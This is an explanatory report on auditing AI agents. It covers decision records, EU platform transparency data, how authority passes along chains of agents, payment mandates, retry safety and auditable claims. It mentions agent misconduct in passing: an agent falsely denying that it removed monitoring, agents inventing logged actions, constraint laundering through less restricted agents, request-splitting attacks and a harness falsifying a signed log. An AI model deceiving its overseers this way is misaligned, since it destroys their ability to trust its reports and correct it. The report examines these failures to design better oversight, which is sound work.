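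Brandes invented a dispute over whether an item in a dataset should carry the label "medical device" to show how far a well-formed record can mislead. Two people voted one way and one the other, and a model's answer matched the minority's. Brandes then rewrote the record to show that everyone had agreed. The false version passes every automatic check, and a careful reader would find it usable. The disagreement would appear only in the labelling platform's own log, which the person who settled the dispute didn't write. The refund record could be false in the same way if the agent entered a fraud check at 11.19 that it had never run.

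The opposite example is a true record of a bad decision. A rule flags any change to what a clinical trial measures if researchers made it after they began enrolling patients. In Brandes's invented case, the system wrongly flags a change made before the study started. The record includes the start date and shows that the system read it but never compared it with the date of the change. Anyone who applies the rule to the listed evidence will get a different answer and can see from the record where to object. Likewise, a truthful record of a £540 refund under a £500 limit would let a reader spot the error in seconds.

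Fidelity also covers timing. The decision-maker should write the record when issuing the decision, so that it gives the actual grounds for the decision. American courts similarly hold an agency to the reasons it gave at the time. By default, Brandes's checks flag any record created more than 24 hours after the decision was issued. But the creation time is an entry in the record, so whoever writes the record can enter the wrong time, by mistake or deliberately.

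### Tests on 164 faulty records

Brandes tested the checks on three synthetic records, which covered the label, the image and the clinical trial, and on 164 altered copies with one defect each. Brandes first ran schema validation, the basic test of whether a file has the required structure, and then three checks written for the study.

| Defect | Copies | Caught by schema validation |
|---|---|---|
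| A required section is missing | 51 | 51 |
| An answer to one of the ten questions is blank | 60 | 0 |
| A detail required for that type of decision is missing | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record conflict, such as a rule that cites unlisted evidence | 30 | 0 |

The further checks caught the other 113, but this was inevitable because one author designed the schema, the checks and the defects, and deliberately chose the last three kinds of defect to pass the schema. Brandes acknowledges this and warns against treating 51 out of 164 as a detection rate for real records.

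Two other results are more informative, because a single example is enough to make the point. Brandes removed as much from a record as the schema allowed, and the record still validated even though all 19 fields that answer the questions were empty. The five example records supplied with the format passed every check, including the new ones, but they all gave the same instructions for challenges, so someone disputing a data label would have been told the same thing as someone disputing the admission of a piece of software. Brandes had produced those examples from a template, as a busy organisation might.

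### What platforms report to the EU

The Digital Services Act provides a test case because Brandes didn't design its record format. When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account in the EU, it must give the user a statement of reasons and send a version without personal data to a public database. For that version, the European Commission's *API and Schema* requires platforms to describe the facts they relied on, name the legal or contractual ground and explain why the content falls under it. Platforms can also mark the decision as fully, partly or not automated.

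Brandes matched the schema's 35 fields to the ten questions. The fields fully cover four: the material, the decision-maker, the rule, and the result with its scope. They partly cover two more. The original assertion has no separate field, and the only field that can limit what the result establishes is an optional yes-or-no field on whether the content was also illegal. No field covers the other four questions, which are why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could re-derive it, and how to challenge it. The missing field for challenges is a less serious gap, since the law requires platforms to explain the options for redress in the statement they send to the user.

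The full mark for "who decided" is generous. Brandes awards it because each entry names the platform and shows whether the decision was automated. That may be enough for a user choosing whom to complain to, but a regulator couldn't use it to find out which team had set the rule or whether a moderator had the right to close an account.

Real statements contain less than the schema allows. Brandes took 25 statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. Only two addressed any of the four questions that have no field. In one of these, the platform told a host that they could offer short stays again once they updated their registration details. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for facts. Another admitted that it had copied a date from a different field so that the upload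 would work. The sample is small, and 23 of the statements came from one day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent person has repeated the grading. The sample can show that such entries exist, but its percentages could be far from those for the billions of statements in the database.

*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025), a larger study covering 1.58 billion moderation decisions, found similar problems. Platforms always filled in the compulsory fields, but on average they used one vague catch-all category in about 41% of recent cases. The study also found 12,010 TikTok entries in which the moderation date came before the content's publication date. Comparing dates, as some of Brandes's checks do, would have caught these errors.

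Outsiders have trouble judging whether a record is accurate, as the field for automation shows. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' summary reports. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but marked none of their individual statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as not automated, although it had acted almost instantly. Different definitions may explain some of these discrepancies. Because the same company writes both the statements and the summary, comparing them can reveal a contradiction but not which version is true.

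### Recording the decision as the agent works

Some designers would have the system write the record while it decides. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes software for decisions such as appeals against a health insurer's refusal to pay. The agent works through named steps, such as retrieving evidence, checking it against rules and challenging its own conclusion. Every step adds an entry to a ledger, which Seck calls the "primary output" of the computation. When the agent chooses its next step, the system records the choice and the stated reason before that step runs. Each entry carries a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so if anyone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match.

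Brandes starts from what a later reader needs and Seck from what the system does, and the two approaches fit together well. Seck's approach largely solves the timing problem, because nobody has to reconstruct the reasons a month later. But the agent's reasons are still text from a language model, and the chain shows only that nobody has changed them since. In Seck's own tests, one comparison system wrote a long analysis that correctly found that a patient did not meet the insurer's criteria, and then overturned the refusal anyway. A reader who relied on that analysis would have had the wrong explanation for the result.

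The tests cover only 11 appeals. Seck reports 10 correct decisions, but the paper's case-by-case table shows nine. The table also shows five and four for the two comparison systems, each one fewer than the reported total. Both errors shown for Seck's system went to a human reviewer before taking effect. The comparison systems consisted only of prompts and had no review stage. The tests didn't measure whether an outsider could use the ledger to explain or challenge a decision.

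A record that the system writes as it goes can also vanish in a crash. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied a control system that saves the record of each answer before giving the answer to an agent. Across 70 runs with deliberate faults, such as crashes and full disks, and 155,946 requests, every decision the agent received had a record. When Shaw let the database confirm each entry before writing it to disk, five runs lost a total of seven decisions, yet every chain still passed its integrity check. If the refund had been one of the seven, nothing in the chain would have shown that an entry was missing.

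Saving each decision first makes the system slower. On Shaw's laptop, one organisation could make about 58 decisions a second, which is ample for a retailer paying 1,000 refunds an hour but perhaps not for a large payment network. Another 4,548 decisions were recorded but reached the agent after it had stopped waiting. An entry that approves a £420 payment therefore doesn't prove that the retailer paid it, so the record should also point to the payment confirmation.

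### When people write for the auditor

People behave differently when they know someone will read their records, often for the better. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. Of the 58 who thought record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive. One wrote that colleagues now took documentation more seriously.

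But 23 of the 100 respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing information in bulk to fit their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. Brandes cites the survey as evidence that some respondents saw colleagues adjust or falsify records, and the account of bulk changes is the clearest support for that claim. Chappidi and colleagues give a longer list of tactics, including falsification, but they present these as things they think people *may* do. The respondents came from an online recruitment site and reported on their own workplaces, so the survey can't establish how common any of this is.

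Nearly half of the respondents (47%) said that their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. This suggests a motive to make the records look tidy, for example if a manager's bonus depends on how few refunds break the rules.

To test a record's fidelity, an organisation has to compare it with something the decision-maker didn't write. A person who knows the ten questions can write ten plausible answers. An agent can write them faster, and its answers may be as false as the OpenAI agent's denial that it had removed a program's monitoring. Adding required fields won't fix this. For the refund, the fraud team's system should show a query at 11.19, the payment provider should show £420 leaving the account, and the head of customer service should hold a dated copy of mandate 12. A claim about every refund in a month would also need evidence that no refund is missing,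 as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out.

The retailer doesn't need to do this for every payment. Checking a random sample would make false entries risky, as long as the people and agents who write the records can't predict which ones an auditor will pick. The retailer could also save regular copies of the records where the staff under review can't edit them. Comparing the auditor's version with the previous week's copy would help catch bulk changes made before the audit.

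## How does authority pass through a chain of AI agents, and where is it lost?

The £420 refund was fairly easy to trace when one agent paid it under one mandate from the head of customer service. Suppose the retailer splits the job among three agents. A complaints agent deals with the customer, an assessment agent judges the photograph and sets the amount, and a payment agent sends the money. Only the complaints agent has a mandate from a person. The payment agent acts because another agent asked it to, so a reader has to trace its authority back through two handoffs.

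### From a person to an agent

OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read someone's calendar, lets people give software limited access to an account without handing over a password. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how to use OAuth and related standards for agents. They call their model the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. For the complaints agent, it would work roughly like this:

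1. The retailer gives the agent its own identifier and a short-lived credential to prove that the identifier belongs to it. The language model inside the agent must not have access to the credential, because a malicious message could trick the model into revealing it.
2. The head of customer service logs in to an authorization server and approves the access the agent has requested.
3. The agent proves its identity to the server and receives an access token. The token identifies the agent, the person it acts for and the services that may accept it. It also contains the scope of the access and an expiry time.
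4. The agent presents the token to the refund service, which checks it before doing anything.
5. If the head of customer service withdraws her permission, the server can notify the services that rely on it. They must then stop accepting the old token without undue delay.

A grant is permission from an authorization server. Services can check it without relying on the agent that uses it, so it is better evidence than the agent's own statement that somebody approved the refund. Even when someone clicks "yes" in the agent's chat window, AIMS requires the agent to turn that confirmation into a grant from the server before it acts.

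If the complaints agent forwards its token to another service, whoever receives it can do everything the complaints agent can. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the token for a new one instead. A transaction token, for example, covers a single transaction and its details, so a thief who found one for a £420 refund in a log file couldn't use it to pay out £4,200.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, doubt that OAuth suits long chains. Each handoff needs another token nested inside the last, and nobody can change a token's contents once the server has issued it. They would treat delegation more like a contract, with terms such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware" that the system checks whenever the agent requests an action. This adapts better to changing conditions, but every service then needs access to an up-to-date record of who has delegated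 what.

### The subset rule

Whichever technology carries the authority, nobody should be able to pass on more than they have. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling agents while they run, states the rule formally. Let p₀ be the person who starts the work and p₁, p₂ and so on be the agents that receive it in turn. Treat the authority of each as a set of permitted actions. Then:

auth₀ = authority(p₀)

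authₖ₊₁ = authₖ ∩ authority(pₖ₊₁) ⊆ authₖ

The symbol ∩ means the actions that two sets share, and ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. An agent may take an action only if its own limits and those of everyone before it in the chain allow that action. Authority can therefore shrink or stay the same at a handoff, but it can't grow.

For the refund, this means taking the lowest amount, the regions that all the limits have in common and the earliest expiry time. Suppose the retailer has set these limits:

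| Party | Its own limits | Authority left for this job |
|---|---|---|
| Head of customer service | £2,000; UK, Ireland and France; until 31 December | £2,000; UK, Ireland and France; until 31 December |
| Complaints agent | £500; UK and Ireland; until 18.00 today | £500; UK and Ireland; until 18.00 today |
| Assessment agent | £450; UK and France; until 12.00 today | £450; UK; until 12.00 today |
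| Payment agent | £1,000; UK, Ireland and France; until 20.00 today | £450; UK; until 12.00 today |

A £420 refund to a customer in Leeds at 11.20 is within the remaining authority. The payment agent's own limits would also allow a £900 refund to a customer in Dublin at 19.00, but the amount, region and time are all outside the authority passed down the chain.

The last handoff removes no permissions, and people disagree about whether that is acceptable. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends that a sub-agent always receive fewer permissions than its parent. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, another early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, allows a delegate to pass on everything it holds. The assessment agent would be wise to narrow the permission to £420 on this one order, but requiring a reduction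 at every step would be arbitrary when the next agent needs all the permissions that remain.

Now suppose the head of customer service withdraws the complaints agent's mandate at 11.18, just after the assessment agent has passed on the job. The complaints agent's set of permitted actions becomes empty, and so does any intersection that includes it. The payment agent therefore has no authority to pay this refund at 11.20, although its own £1,000 limit hasn't changed. Refunds it paid before 11.18 are still authorised, and it can still do jobs that didn't come through the complaints agent. If the head of customer service had withdrawn only the assessment agent's permission, the complaints agent could have sent the job to a different assessor.

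The rule is harder to apply than it looks in the table, because somebody has to decide what belongs in the sets. In O'Reilly's example, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to pay a supplier, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to transfer the money. For safety, only the banking agent should be able to move money. But if the sets list technical permissions, the bookkeeping agent's set contains no transfers, so the intersection is empty and the supplier never gets paid. The sets need to contain decisions, such as approving payments of up to £450 to UK customers, and access to the bank needs to be controlled separately. Bucci and colleagues allow for this by letting a delegate combine the authority it receives with permissions it already holds.

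### Recording the chain

A later reader needs the chain as well as the final limit. Besanson proposes that every action in the system's records carry six items, which together make up an attribution tuple:

α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C_eval⟩

| Item | Meaning | Entry for the £420 refund |
|---|---|---|
| P | The call chain | Head of customer service, complaints agent, assessment agent, payment agent |
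| planner | The agent that chose the action | Assessment agent |
| executor | The agent that called the tool | Payment agent |
| tool | The tool it used | The payment provider's refund service |
| auth | The authority left at that moment | £450; UK; until 12.00 |
| C_eval | The constraints the system checked, and the results | Amount, region and expiry passed; no fraud review open at 11.19 |

An investigator who had just the executor's name would start with the payment agent, which only followed a request. With the tuple, they would start with the assessment agent if the amount was wrong, or the head of customer service if the limit was wrong. Besanson also wants the records to form a tree, with each agent's entries attached to the handoff that caused them. If the complaints agent replaced the other agents' entries with a summary such as "refund approved", a reader could no longer tell who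 had approved the refund.

The list of constraints helps expose what Besanson calls constraint laundering, in which an agent that isn't allowed to do something gets a less restricted agent to do it. The complaints agent must not refund a customer who is under fraud review, but the payment agent has no such restriction and can't see the fraud team's system. Under SARC, the restriction is passed along with the job and checked at the last agent in the chain that can check it, which here is the assessment agent, because it can see the fraud system. It would be safer to let the payment agent see whether a review is open, and nothing else in the fraud system, since a review could open after the assessment agent's check.

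SARC exists only as a design and a prototype. Besanson tested it on a simulated purchasing task, where it allowed no violations of its strict rules when the checks were exact. When Besanson made the checks less reliable, violations appeared roughly in line with the errors. These results support putting checks before actions, but they don't show how well a company would describe its own rules or how often real chains break.

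### When an agent uses someone else's credentials

The simplest way to break the chain is to let an agent log in as a person instead of granting it authority. This hides who made the decision and, with several agents, also bypasses the subset rule. If the payment agent uses the login of the head of customer service, the payment system applies her £2,000 limit instead of the £450 that remained after the handoffs. Ibrahim and Li therefore want agents to have their own identities and to act only under a delegation from a user, without impersonating anyone.

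A separate identity isn't enough if the tool checks only the last agent in the chain. Suppose the payment agent uses its own credential, as it should, and the payment provider checks only that credential. The £900 refund to Dublin would go through, because the credential has a £1,000 limit and covers Ireland. Besanson argues that the tool must apply the authority of the whole chain. That is a lot to ask of an outside provider, so the retailer might need its own checkpoint in front of the provider.

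Service accounts, which are logins for programs, cause similar trouble when several agents share one, as OpenAI's agents did. The O'Reilly article describes another problem, "ghost permissions", where a finance assistant with access to customer transactions asks a summarising agent to work on them. The summarising agent then handles the records although no rule gave it access, so an auditor who looked up its permissions would find nothing about customer transactions.

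### Valid when issued, invalid when used

Bucci and colleagues argue that systems often check authority when a session starts and then assume it still holds each time the agent acts. They add that most systems continue even if a service can't complete a later check. They propose refusing the action by default unless a designer has justified an exception, such as emergency access. Refusal is usually the right default for a refund because the customer can wait an hour.

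Short expiry times reduce the risk but work less well for fast agents. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a proof by Parakhin that the number of unauthorised actions an agent can take after a revocation grows with both its speed and the lifetime of its token. An agent that pays 1,000 refunds an hour on a one-hour token could make nearly 1,000 payments after losing permission. If it had to renew its permission after every ten payments, it could make at most ten, however fast it worked. But it would call the authorization server more often and be stopped more often by server outages.

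Even a perfect revocation system depends on somebody revoking the permission. Suppose the head of customer service raises the refund limit to £500 until 18.00 to clear a backlog after a courier strike. The agents clear the backlog by 10.30, but nobody thinks to lower the limit. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution", meaning that valid credentials still authorise actions after their purpose has ended. Whether an agent still has authority to issue a refund under the higher limit at 11.20 depends on the wording of the mandate. If the mandate made the backlog a condition, the authority ended when the backlog was cleared. If it gave only a time, the refund is probably authorised, even though the reason for the higher limit has gone.

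The person who delegated the work may also become unable to change the delegation. Bucci and colleagues want systems to check, before an agent acts, whether that person can still redirect or stop the work. A company can usually handle this by attaching the mandate to a position, so that a deputy can revoke it when the manager is ill. The problem is harder to solve when a personal agent keeps managing someone's money after they have lost the capacity to supervise it.

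### When permitted steps add up to too much

The subset rule tests one action at a time. If the complaints agent splits a £1,260 claim for three vases into three refunds of £420, each refund is below the £450 limit, but their total is almost three times that limit. To catch this, the retailer needs a limit on total refunds for each order or customer, and a running total that every agent involved must use.

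Separate grants of authority can combine in the same way. Suppose customer service lets an agent refund up to £500, while marketing lets it give unhappy customers up to £200 in credit. If the agent uses both in full on one complaint, the customer gets £700. Neither manager approved that total, yet each department's records look correct on their own. In the related case where one action needs approval from several people, SARC requires all of them to approve unless the designer has expressly said that one is enough. That rule works for a large refund that needs both a manager and the finance team, but it doesn't stop an agent from using two independent permissions one after the other, so somebody has to define what counts as a single decision.

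Agents can also disclose too much together even when each stays within its permissions. *Authorization Propagation* describes two agents that each read a dataset they are allowed to use, and a third that combines the results into an answer for a user. That answer may reveal something that neither dataset would reveal alone. The paper also cites tests in which an attack that split a harmful request into harmless-looking tasks succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. Data can also leak without an attacker, through steps that each look routine. In an O'Reilly example, an agent that is allowed to read quarterly revenue figures passes them to a charting agent, which sends them to a service outside the company to draw the graph.

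### Retrying after a lost acknowledgement

Ordinary software failures can create a less obvious gap. Suppose the payment agent requests the £420 refund at 11.20 and the provider pays it, but the confirmation never arrives. The head of customer service withdraws the mandate at 11.21. A replacement process picks up the unfinished job at 11.22 with an old approval but no current permission, and it cannot tell from its own records whether the customer has the money.

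Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, tested four ways of dealing with this kind of situation:

- *Cached retry* sends the payment again under the old approval, with a new reference number.
- *Revalidation* sends it again with a new reference number, but only if the permission is still current.
- *Stable-key retry* sends it again with the original reference number, so that a provider that supports this can ignore the duplicate.
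- *Reconciliation* never sends it again. It looks for evidence of the first payment and records the payment if it finds any. Otherwise, it marks the result as unknown and keeps the money set aside.

They tried each method with 14 sequences of events and three kinds of provider. One recognised duplicates for a limited time, another let the retailer look up earlier requests but didn't stop duplicates, and the last did neither. They ran every combination on two common systems for managing long-running work, LangGraph and Temporal, for a total of 336 runs. Each run involved one invented refund that the system should pay no more than once. A separate program compared the outcome with a complete list of payments that the recovering process had no access to. Both systems gave the same outcomes, so the table shows each method's 42 runs on a single system.

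| Method | Passed | Payment correctly completed | Correctly refused | Left unresolved | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached retry | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| Revalidation | 36 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable-key retry | 31 | 16 | 15 | 0 | 11 |
| Reconciliation | 42 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 0 |

Cached retry reported 27 successes, but in 12 of them it paid twice. Revalidation stopped new payments after a revocation but still made six duplicates, because the permission was current each time and a permission check doesn't show whether a payment has already been made. With stable-key retry, nine runs made too many payments because the provider didn't recognise duplicates or had stopped checking for them. Six runs repeated a request without current permission, and some runs had both faults.

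Reconciliation passed every run but left six unresolved. In three of these, the provider offered no way to find out what had happened. In the other three, the first request was still in progress, so a search that found nothing didn't prove the payment would never go through. When the system had saved the provider's confirmation before the interruption, reconciliation could resolve the run even with the least helpful kind of provider.

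The method depends on a separate permission to look up past payments, which in the tests stayed valid after the permission to pay was revoked. A retailer that revokes both at once may prevent a duplicate payment but lose the ability to check whether the first one went through. The mandate should also cover retries. Marla and Bhatnagar treat a repeated request as a new use of authority that needs current permission, but acknowledge that other designs let a system resend a request under the original approval. If the provider completes the first request after the revocation, they don't count that as a new violation, because the agent had authority when it sent the request.

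The study doesn't show how often retries go wrong. Marla and Bhatnagar wrote the methods, the simulated providers and the checking program, and used no language model or real payment service. The two systems ran the same application code, so their agreement isn't surprising. But a single duplicate payment is enough to show that a current permission doesn't make a retry safe.

### What AIMS records

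AIMS would make the chain easier to follow than most logs do. It requires organisations to keep audit records that reveal tampering. At a minimum, these identify the agent, the person or system it acted for (if any), the tool, the requested action, whether it was allowed, and the time. They also include any revocation and its cause, so a reader could tell a refund made under a valid mandate from one made under a revoked mandate.

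The minimum doesn't include every agent in between. Kasselman and colleagues say operators should be able to reconstruct the complete chain, but they don't require it. A valid record of the 11.20 payment might therefore list the payment agent and the head of customer service but omit the agent that set the amount. And when an agent obtains access on its own behalf, which AIMS permits, the record may not identify any person.

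AIMS also leaves out how an instruction becomes a set of permissions. If the head of customer service tells the complaints agent to "sort out the damaged orders", a person or some software has to turn that into access to particular tools up to particular limits. AIMS doesn't set a format for an organisation's policies either, or define what counts as complying with them. That scope is sensible for a technical document that has to work in both a bank and a flower shop, but it excludes much of what a later reader would want to know about the £500 limit.

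These details come from the July 2026 version of the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues. A software identity working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has since adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft, according to an IETF record updated on 9 September. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which could still change a good deal.

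*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual proposal from an author at Anthropic, adapts AIMS for platforms that run many agents for each customer. Each agent gets an identifier that the platform never gives to another agent. If the platform reused identifiers, an investigator reading old records could identify the wrong agent.

### What a payment mandate records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers the narrower case of a customer's agent buying something. It gives the shop and the payment companies signed evidence of what the customer allowed. Suppose the customer with the smashed vase tells her shopping agent to buy a replacement for up to £450 by Friday, then goes to work. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts "open" mandates containing these constraints. She approves them on a trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code, not a language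 model. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them.

When the agent finds a vase for £420, the shop signs the contents of the basket. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that purchase and payment, and sends them with the customer's open ones. Before the purchase goes ahead, the shop and the payment companies use ordinary code to check that it meets the constraints. Signed receipts record whether they accepted it. If the customer later disputes the order, an investigator can compare what she allowed with what the agent bought.

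Each closed mandate contains a code calculated from the signed basket, so attaching the mandate to a different basket would be detected. Bucci and colleagues describe a system that lacked such a link. It signed permissions and requests separately, and an attacker attached a new request to somebody else's valid permission. The designers fixed this by having one signature cover both.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it sounds. AP2 can accept a mandate signed by an approved agent provider instead of the customer. The signature then shows that the provider vouched for her consent, so an investigator may also need the provider's records. To protect her privacy, the agent gives each company only the constraints that company needs, so the shop may have just part of what she approved.

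AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what the customer wants. If she asked for "something like the old one" and the agent turned that into "any vase under £450", the mandate contains only the agent's version. Her signature shows that she approved that wording, not that it matched her request. The specification also leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another for later, and doesn't say how long anyone must keep the mandates or how an investigator can retrieve them.

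Google is transferring the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure sign-in. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the announcement to 28 April 2026. Google says in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the transfer will keep the protocol independent of any one platform. The FIDO Alliance is using contributions from Google and Mastercard as a starting point for its own specifications. Another of its groups is working on how to distinguish users' actions from their agents' actions, which was one issue in the dispute between Amazon and the makers of shopping assistants.

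EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agents. The framework would give companies involved in a card payment access to information about what the consumer had authorised, which they don't routinely exchange today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, wrote in September that there was still no settled way to confirm who or what was behind an agent's transaction, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

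### Permission without a decision to delegate

Even if every token is valid and every handoff follows the subset rule, the records show only that the system allowed the action, not that the organisation meant to delegate the decision. Suppose a technician sets up the complaints agent by copying the settings of an older one and leaves its refund limit at £5,000. The head of customer service wanted £500, but the approval screen shows only "manage refunds", and she accepts. The agent then pays a £900 refund. An investigator who checked the grant would find it genuine, unexpired and correctly passed down the chain.

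The formula can't detect this error because it starts from authority(p₀), which is whatever somebody entered in the system. Later handoffs can narrow a mistaken grant but can't correct it. An investigator would have to compare the grant with a record outside the authorization system, such as the signed mandate or the minutes of the meeting that set the limit. Whether the click counts as the manager's own decision is a separate question.

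Sometimes the number is right, but the organisation has never considered the kind of decision the agent is making. The retailer lets its assessment agent accept or refuse individual claims. After a run of suspicious photographs, the agent starts refusing every claim from one postcode. It has permission for each refusal, but together the refusals amount to a new policy, and nobody at the retailer has decided that an agent can make policy.

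## How can an auditor check that an agent's actions were authorised?

An audit usually starts from a claim the organisation has made about its agent, such as "a person approves every external email". This example comes from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by Zhao and colleagues, in which an invented firm's agent summarises files and emails documents. Nobody can check the claim as worded, because "approves" could mean reading the email, clicking a button or agreeing to a batch of twenty that morning. The claim also has no dates and doesn't identify the records that would prove it, so two honest auditors could reach opposite results from the same files.

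Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict and the auditor can obtain the records it names. They adapted this test from professional assurance, where an auditor checks before accepting a job that there are suitable criteria to test against and that the evidence will be available. The firm's rewritten email claim passes, but "Our agent is safe" fails because it names no policy.

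| What the claim must specify | The firm's version |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3. Every email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before sending. |
| Actions and period | The agent's external emails with attachments, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
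| Decision rule | One email that breaks P-7 contradicts the claim. Support requires evidence on every email. |

The new claim is narrower than the original sentence because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A firm that passed this audit and kept the old sentence on its website would be claiming more than the auditor checked. Settling the terms early also prevents the firm from deciding, after seeing an embarrassing email, that the email was never covered.

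### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

For a claim that every action met a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- *Contradicted* means the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the fault is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- *Supported* means there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and that each one met the policy.
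- *Undecidable* covers everything else, and the auditor must name the record that is missing.

One bad email contradicts the claim, and good emails support it only if the auditor can rule out bad ones. This standard is severe for a firm that gets one email in 10,000 wrong, but the firm chose to make a claim about "every" email. Professional auditors also consider how serious an error is and often test a sample, but Zhao and colleagues don't address either practice. A firm could instead claim an error rate below a stated level, but testing that claim would require a different decision rule.

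### The email case

Zhao and colleagues then show how the verdict depends on the evidence. They invented the records for teaching and ran no agent.

| What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which let it email any address and include an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| For email tx-19, matching entries in all three logs | This email met the policy |
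| For email tx-23, a click in the agent's chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete server log | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| For email tx-31, no grant in the agent's log, and no server log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

On 4 March at 10:02:11, the authorization server recorded that a user called alvarez had approved a grant for tx-19. The agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway logged its delivery a second after that. The gateway also calculated a hash of the attachment, a short code that changes if the file does. This hash matched the one in the grant, so the records from these three systems together show that the agent sent the file the grant covered.

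Two days later the agent sent tx-23, with an attachment, to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation under alvarez's name, with the time, the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent's own interface wrote that entry, so it doesn't prove that alvarez approved the email. The authorization server had no grant for the email, and P-7 requires one. Like AIMS, P-7 doesn't accept a click in the chat window as a substitute. The missing grant shows that the firm broke its own policy, though alvarez may still have wanted the email sent.

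A storage migration had destroyed the server's log for the hour relevant to tx-31. The auditor should not report a violation, because the missing log may have contained a valid grant, but should report the loss separately as a failure of record-keeping. A similar loss could also make the email tx-23 undecidable. If the missing hour came before 6 March and grants stayed valid for several days, the lost log could have contained the grant for that email.

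The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have been using the same account. The gateway recorded only the account. If it had also recorded which program connected to it, the auditor could probably have found out who sent the email.

### What agents add to an ordinary audit

Auditors of company accounts already face missing and unreliable records. Zhao and colleagues argue that agents make three conditions especially important, and prove that support is impossible without them. The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never invents any, and that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record what passes through them.

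The proofs all compare two possible histories that leave the auditor with identical records. For example, in one version of March every email had a valid grant, and in the other, one email didn't. Any rule that relies only on the records must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong if one email lacked a valid grant, and "contradicted" would be wrong if every email had one, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

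An agent's log alone cannot show that all its actions were authorised, even if every entry is in order. If the agent sent an unapproved email and didn't log it, the log would be the same as if the email had never been sent. The auditor needs evidence that would reveal such an email, such as the log of a gateway that all email must pass through. Checking each log against the other finds emails missing from the agent's log and entries for emails that never went out.

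The retailer can check refunds against the payment provider's own list, but it has no second record of refusals. If the assessment agent turned down every claim from one postcode and left some of those refusals out of its log, the provider's records would look the same as if those customers had never complained. The retailer would need another record to compare, such as a count of incoming complaints kept by a system the agent can't change.

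Approval must also cover the details of the action. If the independent record shows only that alvarez approved "an email" at 10:02, alvarez could have approved a different recipient or file. The minimum audit record under AIMS doesn't have to include details such as the recipient, so a firm could meet that minimum and still be unable to support its claim about P-7. For a refund, the approval would need to cover at least the amount and the order.

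The remaining condition is that the log is both complete and unaltered. A digital signature shows who vouched for a set of entries, and a hash chain, the series of linked codes used in Seck's ledger, exposes later changes to them. If an outsider holds a checkpoint, a copy of the chain's latest code, the firm can't rewrite the entries up to that point without detection. But these checks can't reveal an email that nobody logged, because its absence doesn't change any entry, signature or checkpoint.

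These results depend on their assumptions, and agents do sometimes invent actions, as some of OpenAI's did in July. Allowing for invented actions makes support no easier, because the auditor has more possible histories to rule out. It also weakens some contradictions. For tx-23, the gateway's log shows that an email left the account, but only the agent's own entry identifies the agent as the sender. Meeting all three conditions isn't always enough for support, since a gateway's log may miss emails if the agent can bypass the gateway.

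### How a signed log can leave things out

The clearest experimental evidence comes from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied harnesses, the programs that run a model, call its tools and usually write the log. The study gave one harness a hash chain and made the harness falsify its log as it worked. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had calculated it from the false entries.

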